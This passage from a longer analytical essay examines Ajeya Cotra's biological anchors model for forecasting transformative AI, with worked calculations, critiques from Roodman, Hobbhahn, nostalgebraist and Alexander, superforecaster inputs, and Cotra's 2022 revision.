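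These limits also determine how much the dispute over algorithmic progress matters. Suppose the requirement is four orders of magnitude above today's effective compute. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, reaching the requirement takes 3.4 years if algorithms improve threefold a year and 2.4 years if they improve tenfold, a difference of one year. If spending stops growing and physical compute increases by just 30% a year, it takes 6.8 years at threefold and 3.6 at tenfold. If most efficiency gains also depend on larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, algorithmic progress would slow too. With algorithms improving 1.5-fold a year and physical compute still growing 30%, reaching the requirement would take almost fourteen years.

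## Turning requirement and supply into a probability for each year

Cotra's requirement is made up of six anchors, each with its own distribution, so her forecast for any year is a weighted average. For each anchor she calculates the probability that a developer could afford the training run by that year, multiplies it by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results:

P(t) = w₁ × P(R₁/a₁(t) ≤ C(t)) + … + w₆ × P(R₆/a₆(t) ≤ C(t))

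Here w₁ is the weight of the first anchor, R₁ is the training compute it implies with 2020 algorithms, and a₁(t) is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced R₁ by year t. C(t) is the physical compute of the largest affordable training run. She reserves 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are too low, and this 10% adds nothing to the sum.

### The calculation for 2050

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten. Cotra assumed that this would double every 2.5 years, reaching 4 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar by 2050. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until about 2040, then grow more slowly and level off at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. She expected that GDP to grow by 3% a year. American GDP was $21 trillion in 2020, so the cap would be about $500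 billion in 2050, enough for 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

She also assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. If the halving time is three years for every anchor, each requirement falls by a factor of about 1,000 between 2020 and 2050.

The table below is a rough version of her calculation. It treats each anchor as a symmetric bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation is five orders of magnitude for the lifetime and evolution anchors. For the others it is four, which is a round guess.

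| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement with 2050 algorithms (FLOP) | Share at or below 2 × 10^32 FLOP | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^25 | 93% | 4.6 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^28 | 86% | 17.2 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^31 | 58% | 17.4 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^35 | 25% | 3.8 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^30 | 68% | 6.8 |
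| Evolution | 10% | 10^38 | 13% | 1.3 |
| None of them | 10% | none | 0% | 0 |

The total is 51%. Cotra's own model, which has skewed distributions and a separate rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor, gives 8% for 2030, about 46% for 2050, and 78% for 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2052 and 75% around 2085. It rises by almost two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 but by about 0.6 a year after that, largely because spending has reached its cap.

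Cotra also ran the model with aggressive and conservative assumptions, which gave medians of about 2040 and 2090. She thought her main curve was somewhat too high in the early years, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could delay developers. She thought it was too low in the later years, because by then researchers would probably have found ways to build TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020. In August 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

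### How much an error changes the date

If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the time it takes to close a gap is the number of orders of magnitude in the gap divided by log₁₀ g. For a gap of ten orders of magnitude:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close the gap | Years added if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 25 | 2.5 |
| 3.6-fold | 18 | 1.8 |
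| 10.7-fold | 10 | 1.0 |

Cotra's doubling times for the years after 2025 imply growth of 2.1- to 2.5-fold a year. The other two rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 review of her forecast by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. He says that she and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year and that Epoch AI's later data imply 10.7-fold.

Going from 2.5-fold to 10.7-fold growth brings the date forward by 15 years. At 2.5-fold growth, the requirement would have to fall by six orders of magnitude to have the same effect. Alexander therefore thinks the long argument over the anchors was mostly irrelevant. He says the model's dates barely change if you keep only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The rough calculation above gives a similar result, since putting all the weight on the medium-horizon anchor brings its median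 forward by about three years.

The medium-horizon anchor makes little difference because it is in the middle of the range. The short- and long-horizon anchors, however, are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 18 years to cross if compute grows 2.5-fold a year and 7 years if it grows 10.7-fold. Cotra's whole distribution covers 22 orders of magnitude, which take 55 years to cross at the slower rate and 21 at the faster one. Errors in the requirement, including those from the choice of anchor, therefore matter more in forecasts that assume slow growth.

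Growth won't be constant, either, so a forecaster who measures the current rate correctly can still get the date badly wrong by extending that rate for too long. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year for five years and 2.5-fold a year after that, closing the gap takes 17 years instead of 10. The slowdown is larger in Cotra's projection. By 2050, spending is growing only as fast as the economy and effective compute is growing about 1.7-fold a year, so a requirement ten times higher adds more than four years. AI that speeds up AI research, as in Davidson's model, would instead raise the growth rate.

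### Whether to average the anchors

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, objected to the averaging. The anchors contradict one another, though they are all supposed to measure the same quantity. He argued that the Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability curves point by point and rescale the result so that it sums to one. Averaging the curves discards the information that they ought to agree.

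Averaging the anchors and multiplying them can give very different answers. For example, the lifetime anchor has a median of 10^28 FLOP and the evolution anchor has a median of 10^41. If both are bell curves with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, their average is a very wide curve with a hump near each median and a standard deviation of about eight orders of magnitude. Their product is a single hump centred on 3 × 10^34 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 3.5 orders of magnitude. Roodman admitted that it is weird to get an answer in between that matches neither measurement, but he explained that the middle is the least unlikely value if both measurements are of the same thing.

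For Cotra's forecast, the choice matters much more in the early years than for the median. If the rough calculation for 2050 multiplied the six curves instead of averaging them, its median would move by only three or four years, to about 2046. The probability for 2030 would drop from 13% to about 0.1%. (The 13% is higher than Cotra's 8% partly because she cuts some of the probability at low values.)

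Several readers of the review replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first affordable TAI will look like, not measurements of one quantity. Cotra gives some probability to a model trained with a short horizon and some to a model trained with a long one. At most one of these can describe the first TAI, so it makes no sense to require them to agree. On this reading, the weighted sum is ordinary *model averaging*, which weights each hypothesis's prediction by the probability that the hypothesis is right.

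For the gardener's bed of 200 seeds, averaging the predictions for a fresh and a stale packet correctly gives the curve with humps near 100 and 180 seedlings. Multiplying them gives a single hump near 159, a number that would be extremely surprising from either packet.

Multiplying probability distributions is right for independent measurements of the same quantity, while averaging is right for competing hypotheses about it. Cotra's anchors are closer to competing hypotheses. She left the evolution anchor at 10^41 FLOP although she could have argued for less, which would be odd if it were meant as her best measurement of the requirement. Most of the anchors also use the same estimate of the brain's computing speed. An error in that estimate would shift those anchors in the same direction, so multiplying them would count one piece of evidence several times.

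Roodman wanted the least implausible way to reconcile frameworks that disagree so much, rather than a mechanical multiplication, and he wanted to know whether it would point to a single better framework. He suggested one that combines two kinds of training. In the inner kind, a network adjusts its parameters, as an animal learns during its life. In the outer kind, researchers adjust the network's design, as evolution adjusted the design of animals, and testing each new design takes a full run of inner training. The lifetime and evolution anchors then describe two parts of one process, and the forecaster has to estimate how many designs researchers will need to try. That is a better question than how much weight the evolution anchor deserves, though nobody knows the answer to either.

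### Taking the cheapest route

If several routes would each lead to TAI, it should arrive when the cheapest of them becomes affordable. This suggests taking the minimum of the requirements instead of averaging their distributions. Suppose two routes each have a 50% chance of being affordable by 2050. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is affordable is 75%. If both depend entirely on the same unknown, such as the brain's computing speed, the probability stays at 50%.

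Taking the minimum of the six requirements gives silly results if we assume that they are independent and that every route works. With the table's shares for 2050, the probability that at least one is affordable would then be 99.9%. But Cotra doubts the lifetime and genome anchors, so she doesn't believe that every route works.

Her weights already allow loosely for routes that need less compute, since she moved probability from the long-horizon anchor to anchors with lower requirements in case some of the shortcuts work. If each weight is the probability that its anchor describes the working route that needs the least compute, the weighted average is already the distribution of the minimum, and taking the minimum again would count the shortcuts twice. Someone who instead weights each anchor by how plausible it sounds by itself will get a date that is too late, because a route that needs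 more compute keeps its weight even if one that needs less would also work.

### Growth rates as single numbers

Cotra gave the requirement a very wide distribution but entered the growth of supply as fixed numbers. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn objects that the rates at which compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve are uncertain and will change over time, so fixing them makes the probability curve too narrow. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes the same objection at greater length and points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement and called her supply numbers much more tentative.

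Suppose, as an invented example, that the gap between the requirement and current supply is ten orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of five, and that effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The probability that supply has reached the requirement is then 12% after 10 years, 50% after 25 and 98% after 50. If growth is instead equally likely to be 1.6-fold, 2.5-fold or 6.3-fold a year, the probabilities become 17%, 55% and 83%. The added uncertainty about growth hardly moves the middle of the curve, but it makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

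*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* concludes that a corrected curve would be wider and later, because Cotra's forecast for hardware was too optimistic. The price of compute had recently halved about every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5. The post gives a probability of about 80% that her hardware milestones are too ambitious. Its author had thought before 2020 that AI was roughly 10 to 100 years away, and did not think the report narrowed that range much. A commenter replied that the argument about uncertainty should also raise the probability of TAI by 2030, and that the price of compute for large training runs could fall faster than the price of compute in general because of specialised chips and lower-precision arithmetic.

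Hobbhahn made a similar mistake about hardware. In 2022 he expected its progress to slow down, but he later withdrew this because he had relied on figures for a number format that machine learning had mostly stopped using. His other changes moved the forecast earlier. He assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, cut the weights of the genome and evolution anchors to 1% and 3%, and assumed that the model needs about a third of the brain's computation instead of ten times the brain's computation. The smaller model by itself reduces the requirement by almost three orders of magnitude, which is about seven years at 2.5-fold annual growth. His median was 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052.

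Because his version still used fixed growth rates, Hobbhahn widened his personal forecast by hand. It had a 10th percentile of 2028, a median of 2041 and a 75th percentile of 2058. By the end of 2023, his median was 2030 or earlier.

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* did use a probability distribution for growth in compute. It assumed that training compute would keep doubling about every six months for another 8 to 18 years, then slow to the older pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend of exponential improvement in computer chips. The projection reaches the median of Cotra's anchors around August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060. It excludes algorithmic progress, so the date is probably too late. But the interval is 21 years wide even with the requirement fixed at a single number, so Cotra's curve leaves out a lot of uncertainty about growth.

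Cotra published her model as a spreadsheet and a notebook, so readers could change the growth rates themselves. Scott Alexander did this on Astral Codex Ten in 2022. He dropped the genome anchor, gave the other five 20% each, lowered the cap on spending from 1% to 0.1% of GDP, and lowered GDP growth from 3% to 2%. He also assumed faster progress in algorithms and slower progress in hardware. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that these changes "don't really do much". This was a poor test of sensitivity, because he changed everything at once and some of the changes partly offset each other. Faster algorithms raise the yearly growth in effective compute by more than slower hardware lowers it, while the lower spending cap reduces the amount of effective compute by a factor of ten or more.

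In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander moves closer to Hobbhahn's view. He argues that if Cotra had entered the growth rates as distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial number, and the model would have given more weight to very early dates. I think he is right about the early dates. It is less clear that the analysis would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial, because someone would still have had to choose a distribution for it wide enough to include the true rate.

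### Whether the result restates Moore's law

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the forecast depends mainly on the assumption that hardware will keep improving for most of the century, and that the anchors add little to it. If computers improve enough, even an extremely expensive training run eventually becomes affordable.

Nostalgebraist tested this by changing how much hardware improves in Cotra's spreadsheet. In her forecast, FLOP per dollar rises almost nine-million-fold, and the probability of affordable TAI by 2100 is 78%. That probability falls to 52% if the improvement is about 860-fold, and to 34% if there is no improvement.

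These numbers are about what a very wide distribution should produce, although some readers took them as a sign that the model was broken. The first 860-fold improvement, nearly three orders of magnitude, adds 18 percentage points, and the remaining four orders of magnitude add 26. In both cases, each order of magnitude adds a little over six points.

Without Moore's law, growth in spending and better algorithms still give a probability of 34%, so the result doesn't depend on hardware progress alone. But hardware progress accounts for more than half of the 78%, and without it the median is later than 2100. It matters much less between 2020 and 2030, when Cotra's forecast has FLOP per dollar rising only 16-fold.

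Alexander answers in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is still useful for calculating when TAI becomes affordable if hardware progress continues. The comparison with a meteor is too generous, because a hardware slowdown is quite likely. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. One factory cost $17 billion in 2020. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world's entire output by around 2080. Another commenter replied that more expensive factories also make more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady, but this doesn't help once nobody can afford to build the factory.

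Alexander accepts nostalgebraist's broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that its builder has barely researched. Nostalgebraist mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside as another such number, but Alexander thinks it turned out to matter more than Moore's law.

### Running the model on other people's forecasts

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converted supply forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into inputs for Cotra's model, so she did not choose these inputs herself. The paper used the median answers of the tournament's superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting competitions. Just over 30 of them answered each of the three questions the paper used.

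| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| That cost doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

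The tournament had no question about the requirement, so the exercise uses Cotra's distribution for it. With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability that the compute for TAI is affordable is about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. The median is around 2090, about forty years later than Cotra's. It ranges from about 2065 with the most aggressive inputs in the superforecasters' 90% confidence interval to after 2100 with the most conservative.

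Spending makes the biggest difference. A training run that costs $35 million in 2024 and doubles in price every 8.4 years would cost about $300 million in 2050, while Cotra assumes developers will be spending hundreds of billions by then. She worked backward from what a company would pay for a transformative model, whereas many of the superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs.

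Some of the other differences arise because the tournament's questions did not match what Cotra was estimating. Forecasters in the tournament predicted the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the two- to threefold discounts that large buyers get. They also predicted algorithmic progress in image classification, and Cotra had deliberately assumed slower progress for TAI than for such a narrow task.

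By 2023, according to Epoch AI's estimates, the most expensive training run had already cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters predicted for the end of 2024, and FLOP per dollar was outside their 90% interval. Cotra's forecast of FLOP per dollar was also wrong, but closer. The date of 2090 is therefore not much use as a forecast. The exercise is more useful as evidence that the model's output can move by four decades when the requirement stays the same.

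The superforecasters didn't believe the 2090 date either. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% probability of TAI by 2070, but their median answer in a survey at the end of the tournament was 3.75%. The survey defined TAI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. They gave a 13% probability to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world to a comparable degree.

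Part of the difference comes from the definition of TAI. The superforecasters thought AGI more than three times as likely as explosive growth, so they apparently expected that even very capable AI might not speed up the economy that much. But 13% is still far below 35%. Comments during the tournament suggest that many of them would also have rejected the model's assumptions, including its distribution for the requirement.

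The superforecasters' answers were not very consistent, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. They gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at one half or more, yet 38% agreed that AGI will arrive by the end of 2072.

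## Deciding whether the result is a statistical model or a set of priors

In 2022, two commenters on Sam Clarke's post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* argued about whether Cotra's forecast is Bayesian. One of them, Jacob Cannell, had spent a couple of days building a simpler forecasting model and was surprised that people took Cotra's so seriously. He said it wasn't really Bayesian, because it involves no attempt to reproduce the past, and he thought its anchors would fail badly if applied to machine vision or language.

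Another commenter called this unfair, saying that Cotra's model was the best public one by many measures, fitted the past reasonably well, and was certainly Bayesian in the usual sense. The commenter also agreed that Cannell's model fitted the past better and that Cotra's compute requirements were orders of magnitude too high. So they disagreed less about the forecast than about what to call it. Neither calculated how well the anchors fit the past, and Cannell admitted that he would have to study the report more closely to do so.

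### What "Bayesian" means

Cannell defined a Bayesian model as one that multiplies a prior by a likelihood, and he required the prior to give less weight to hypotheses that take more bits to describe. He allowed that Cotra might be using a likelihood implicitly, but said that the likelihood in a Bayesian model is usually explicit.

The requirement about bits comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, in which every extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its prior probability. In standard statistics, priors don't have to be set this way. The gardener based her 30% for a fresh packet on the state of the shed, and she can use that number without measuring the length of any description. There is also no general method for calculating the shortest description.

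A likelihood already penalises vague hypotheses to some extent, even if the prior does not. Suppose the gardener adds a hypothesis under which the germination rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This range includes 80%, which fits eight seedlings out of ten better than the fresh packet's 90% does. But the new hypothesis makes all eleven possible results, from zero to ten seedlings, equally likely, so it gives exactly eight seedlings a probability of only one in eleven, or 9%. Under the fresh-packet hypothesis the probability is 19.4%, about twice as high.

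The remaining argument, about the likelihood, confuses whether a model is Bayesian with whether evidence constrains its answer. The gardener who simulates her flower bed before testing any seeds is a Bayesian in the ordinary sense, since she expresses her beliefs as probabilities and works out what they imply. Statisticians call her chart a prior predictive distribution, because it doesn't yet reflect any test results.

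Statistical models that need no prior are just as common as sets of priors. Hoffmann's scaling law, for example, is a curve chosen to fit the losses of real models. It would be odd to trust it less because a statistician can fit it without a prior.

Even with an explicit likelihood, a model's answer can come mostly from the prior. Davidson built a model like this before his takeoff model. It treats AI research as a series of attempts and counts each past failure as evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors*, he used three definitions of an attempt and arrived at a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036.

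In a simple version of this method, each year is one attempt. If the forecaster's initial chance of success is 1 in N, then after m failures it is 1 in (N + m). The field got its name in 1956, and counting from then, there had been 64 failures by 2020. A forecaster who starts at 1 in 100 is therefore at 1 in 164 in 2020, which gives about 9% for the following 16 years. One who starts at 1 in 300 is at 1 in 364, which gives about 4%. Both have used the same data correctly, but their forecasts differ by about a factor of two because their starting guesses differ.

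### Sorting the inputs

A reader can find out how much evidence constrains a forecast by listing every input that the date depends on and checking where its value came from. An input is *estimated* if another person with the same data and method would get about the same number, *bounded* if data rule out some values but somebody had to choose among the rest, and *judged* if somebody chose it based on an argument or analogy. The inputs include assumptions that aren't stated as numbers, such as the assumption that AI able to write convincing papers would be transformative.

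A forecaster can cite a measurement and then adjust it by judgment, so checking for a citation isn't enough. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on two measured rates, including Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, but lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. One of her reasons was that researchers can work directly on a benchmark, while nobody can yet work directly on reducing the compute needed to train TAI. Another was that TAI might require separate progress in vision, language and movement.

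These are sensible reasons to expect slower progress, but they don't imply any particular rate. Over thirty years, a halving time of 16 months reduces the requirement about six-million-fold, while a halving time of three years reduces it about a thousandfold. Cotra says there is "massive room for judgment" here, in a passage quoted by a reader of *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, her 2022 revision of the forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* quotes her as saying that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. The rate used in the forecast is therefore a judgment, although it started from a measurement.

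The table sorts the main inputs of four models in this way.

| Model | Input | Class | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Computing speed of the brain | bounded | counts of neurons and synapses, which leave a range of about four orders of magnitude |
| Cotra | Size of the model compared with the brain | judged | comparisons between natural and manufactured devices |
| Cotra | Horizon length | judged | the length of animal generations, and possible shortcuts |
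| Cotra | Training data per parameter | estimated | a scaling law, extended to models about 3,000 times larger |
| Cotra | Weights of the anchors | judged | how plausible each anchor seemed |
| Cotra | Algorithmic progress | judged | measured rates, slowed down |
| Cotra | Growth in FLOP per dollar | bounded | a rate between the trend of 2010 to 2018 and Moore's law |
| Cotra | Spending on the largest run | judged | what a company would pay for TAI |
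| Direct Approach | Loss at a given amount of compute | estimated | Hoffmann's scaling law, extended by seven orders of magnitude |
| Direct Approach | Length of text needed to spot the model | judged | a poll of Epoch AI's staff |
| Direct Approach | How far the upper bound is above the true requirement | judged | the builders' opinion |
| Direct Approach | Convincing papers mean TAI | judged | an argument that imitation implies competence |
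| Direct Approach | Algorithmic progress | estimated, then judged | the rate for computer vision, times an uncertain multiplier |
| Davidson | Compute for full automation | judged | Cotra's distribution, raised by one order of magnitude |
| Davidson | Gap between 20% and 100% automation | bounded | a range of one to eight orders of magnitude, without the cases that imply too much automation already |
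| Davidson | Effect of automation on research | judged | a guess at how much the remaining human tasks slow down the rest |
| AI Futures Model | Growth of time horizons so far | estimated | METR's tests |
| AI Futures Model | Shape of the curve beyond the data | judged | an argument that horizons eventually become infinite |
| AI Futures Model | Time horizon an Automated Coder needs | judged | opinions ranging from a month to more than a century |

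Some of these inputs matter far more than others, so counting the rows in each class would be misleading. In all four models, judgement has a large influence on the requirement. Horizon length can change Cotra's requirement by nine orders of magnitude, and the length of text can change the Direct Approach's requirement by 13. Davidson starts from a requirement that was already mostly set by judgement. The AI Futures Model comes closest to a fitted model because METR can keep adding observations, but somebody still has to decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs.

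The poll in the Direct Approach is hard to classify. Its average is an estimate in the sense that Epoch's staff gave the answers and anybody could average them again, but it estimates the staff's opinion. Clarke suspects that most views about AI timelines go back to the same ten or so people, and that everybody else treats the repeated views as independent. A commenter on his post says that somebody with no other evidence about a claim should multiply their own odds by an expert's. If your odds are even and ten people independently give odds of two to one, multiplying brings you to 1,024 to one. If nine of them copied the tenth, you should stop at two to one. A poll of colleagues who talk to one another every day is somewhere between these two cases.

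### The absence of transformative AI as evidence

Cotra does use one observation, that TAI didn't exist yet, in a way that resembles a likelihood. She removed roughly the 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability that fell on the lowest compute requirements. In Bayesian terms, she gave those requirements a likelihood close to zero and all higher ones a likelihood of one.

This is weak evidence because it can't distinguish a requirement of 10^30 FLOP from one of 10^40. It also has little effect on the forecast. The lifetime anchor has a weight of 5%, so the part removed from it is about 1.5% of the total probability, and there is less to remove from the anchors with higher requirements.

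A full Bayesian calculation would also reduce the weight of the lifetime anchor. That anchor gave only a 70% chance to what people had actually observed, namely no TAI. If we give the other possibilities a likelihood of one, the anchor's weight falls from 5% to 3.6%:

0.05 × 0.7 / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95) ≈ 0.036

But Cotra also gives the absence of TAI as a reason for finding this anchor hard to believe, so her 5% may already include the reduction. Nobody can tell whether it does, because she chose the weight by judgement. Similarly, she counts the failure to build a fast video-game learner as substantial evidence against the genome anchor, but doesn't state how much this lowered its weight.

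Cannell was right that the report has no substantial explicit likelihood, and the other commenter was right that it is Bayesian in the ordinary sense. I would call it a set of priors, some well informed, with one weak observation applied at the low end. Cotra considered evidence about the compute requirement in many places, but most of it affected the forecast only through her judgment, so a reader who disagrees about its strength has no calculation to redo.

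### Cotra's 2022 update

In 2020, Cotra's personal probabilities for when TAI would arrive were close to the output of the model she had built, with a median of about 2050. Two years later she revised them to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040.

She lists her reasons for the earlier date roughly in order of importance, and the first ones came from further thought and conversations with colleagues. She had pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought a model that could automate most of AI research would be enough. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year, and the AI scientist would then bring about the changes she had originally expected.

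This also lowered the horizon length. She had expected long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model must learn new skills efficiently. She hadn't seen much evidence that training a model to do this had come to require less compute, but she had decided that the first transformative models might not need the ability, because an AI that writes code can learn from an enormous amount of existing code. Code also contains much of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out a lot of the thinking and experimenting behind it.

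She therefore put significant weight on the possibility of just scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain. Its horizon would be about one second instead of 32 seconds, the middle of her short range, which reduces the short-horizon anchor's compute requirement by one and a half orders of magnitude. She had considered this possibility before but found it less salient. She also wanted spending and research progress to respond to each other, as they do in Davidson's model, instead of following fixed trends.

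New events come lower on her list. Deep learning had kept improving with scale for two years, but this was only modest evidence, since she had already given an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would be enough. Suppose that if scaling were going to fail, there was a 30% chance that the failure would have shown by 2022. Seeing no failure then raises the 80% to about 85%.

Some benchmark scores had also risen faster than forecasters predicted. Cotra had to guess how much to change her forecast in response, because her method gave no clear predictions about what AI could do in the near term. It compared models with animals by size, and nobody knows how well a mouse would write code if mice had been bred for coding.

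Her last change corrected an underestimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Her figure was too low by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to almost ten. At the growth rates in her model, the correction brings the forecast date forward by two and a half to three years. It rests on facts about hardware, but it changed the starting value for 2020 and did not reflect a new trend.

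Cotra summarises part of the revision with a ratio of odds. Her probability of TAI by 2036 had gone from 15% to 35%:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

She reads this as meaning that everything she had seen and thought since 2020 was three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. She calculated this apparent likelihood ratio backwards from two probabilities she had already chosen. It also combines new observations with further thought about the old ones. Realising that a lower bar is sufficient, for example, means that the original prior was badly thought out, and would have been just as good a reason to change the forecast in 2020.

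One new finding even led to an argument about which way the forecast should move. Cotra had assumed that the amount of training data grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. Hoffmann's team found in 2022 that it should grow in direct proportion. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 data points, about nine times as many as in Cotra's worked example. She had set the model's size by comparison with the brain, so the finding increased her requirement.

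A reader was baffled that discovering a better way to train models could delay TAI, since developers could still train them the old way. Another reader explained that the effect depends on what you hold fixed. The compute requirement goes up if TAI needs a model of a certain size trained on the best amount of data, but goes down if TAI needs a certain loss. Hoffmann's experiments don't show which of these to hold fixed, so even whether the data moved the date earlier or later depended on the forecaster's judgement.

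Readers also checked whether the new probabilities were consistent with one another. They imply that the chance of transformative AI having arrived rises by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year over the following decade. Cotra replied that such a drop could make sense, because developers can't keep increasing their spending so quickly for long. Her critic agreed but said she would have to be quite sure that the slowdown would start around 2040 to justify these numbers, because uncertainty about when it starts would make the drop more gradual.

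### Karnofsky's case for bounding the date

Holden Karnofsky reads the anchors model as a bound. In Cold Takes, he contrasts it with climate models, which include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature and predict a particular value. The anchors model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. It also describes a single enormous training run, which he doesn't expect. He thinks companies will more likely broaden many narrow systems gradually, using the money and data these bring in, until some combination of them can automate enough research.

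He therefore uses the model to decide which probabilities are defensible:

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

His reasoning for 2060 starts from the compute that the model predicts developers will be able to afford by then. This would be enough to train an AI ten times the size of the brain on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt even once. Developers would also have had forty years to solve the other problems. He would be mildly surprised if TAI hadn't arrived by then, which for him normally means a probability of 60 or 65%. He lowers this to 50% because he thinks people who predict something so extraordinary have a burden of proof.

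This is a reasonable way to use an estimate of how much compute is sufficient. If brute force will be affordable by some date and the other obstacles can be solved in time, TAI should arrive no later than that. But a cheaper method could arrive at any time, so such an estimate can't show that TAI is less than 50% likely by 2036.

Karnofsky bases the 2036 limit partly on long horizons, which would make training too expensive to happen by then, and partly on his own expectations. He thinks 15 years may be too short to assemble the training data, and he sees no particular reason to expect a completely new approach within that time. He may be right, but horizon length is itself a matter of judgment, and his other reasons come from outside the model. The 2036 limit is also the one that has held up poorly, since the Direct Approach's default median of 2029 implies a probability above 50% by 2036,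 which is outside the range he had sympathy for.

### Whether the builder can get any date she likes

A more general defence of judged models is also that TAI has never arrived, so there are no past arrivals to fit a curve to. A forecaster who refuses to guess at the inputs still has to guess at the date, and will probably make the same assumptions without writing them down. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky concedes that the large number of assumptions counts against the anchors method. He trusts it less than models of how COVID-19 spreads, or climate models, which many experts have worked on for decades, but he still considers it the best available way to make an estimate.

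The worry is that somebody who chooses enough inputs can also choose the answer, perhaps without noticing. Cotra's model allows this, because the medians from her own aggressive and conservative settings are 50 years apart. Anybody who thought 2050 sounded respectable could have reached it using only inputs that were easy to defend.

That doesn't mean she did, and we can't tell from the pressures she describes, because they pushed in opposite directions. She says that a large revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable, which encouraged her to change it slowly. But most of the people around her believed in short timelines, and an early date also made her own career choices look better. She constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although she thought nearly everybody outside her circle would have called them too early. She moved toward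 her friends' view, but she would also have done so if they were right.

Karnofsky's ranges are wide enough to give some protection against this kind of adjustment. Even with the superforecasters' inputs, the anchors model gives 20% by 2050 and 35% by 2070, so its figure for 2060 is probably close to his lower limit of 25%. A builder would have to change several inputs a lot to get clearly outside his range. But the ranges protect only against changes within the model, and the superforecasters also seem to have rejected some of its assumptions.

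Writing down the structure doesn't prevent a builder from adjusting the inputs, but it helps other people find mistakes. This is the best argument for a judged model, and it holds whether or not the date is right. Alexander could trace much of Cotra's error to algorithmic progress because she had published a separate number for it. He couldn't have done so if she had only announced that TAI would probably arrive around 2050.

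A builder can reduce the temptation to tune the inputs by fixing them before calculating a date, or by taking them from people who don't know what date they imply. Inputs chosen this way can still be badly wrong, as the superforecasters' forecasts of hardware and spending were. Candour about an approach's limits also helps, and *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* praises the group behind *AI 2027* for it, but the horizon an Automated Coder needs still has to be guessed.

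The main thing a forecast based on judgment lacks is an early test that could show it is wrong. Cotra's 2020 model predicted when a training run would become affordable, but almost nothing about what AI would be able to do before then. Her recent predictions are easier to check. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she made a set of predictions in January 2026, and developments started to meet them so soon that by 5 March she had published an article admitting she had underestimated AI again.

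## Testing the forecast against what has already happened

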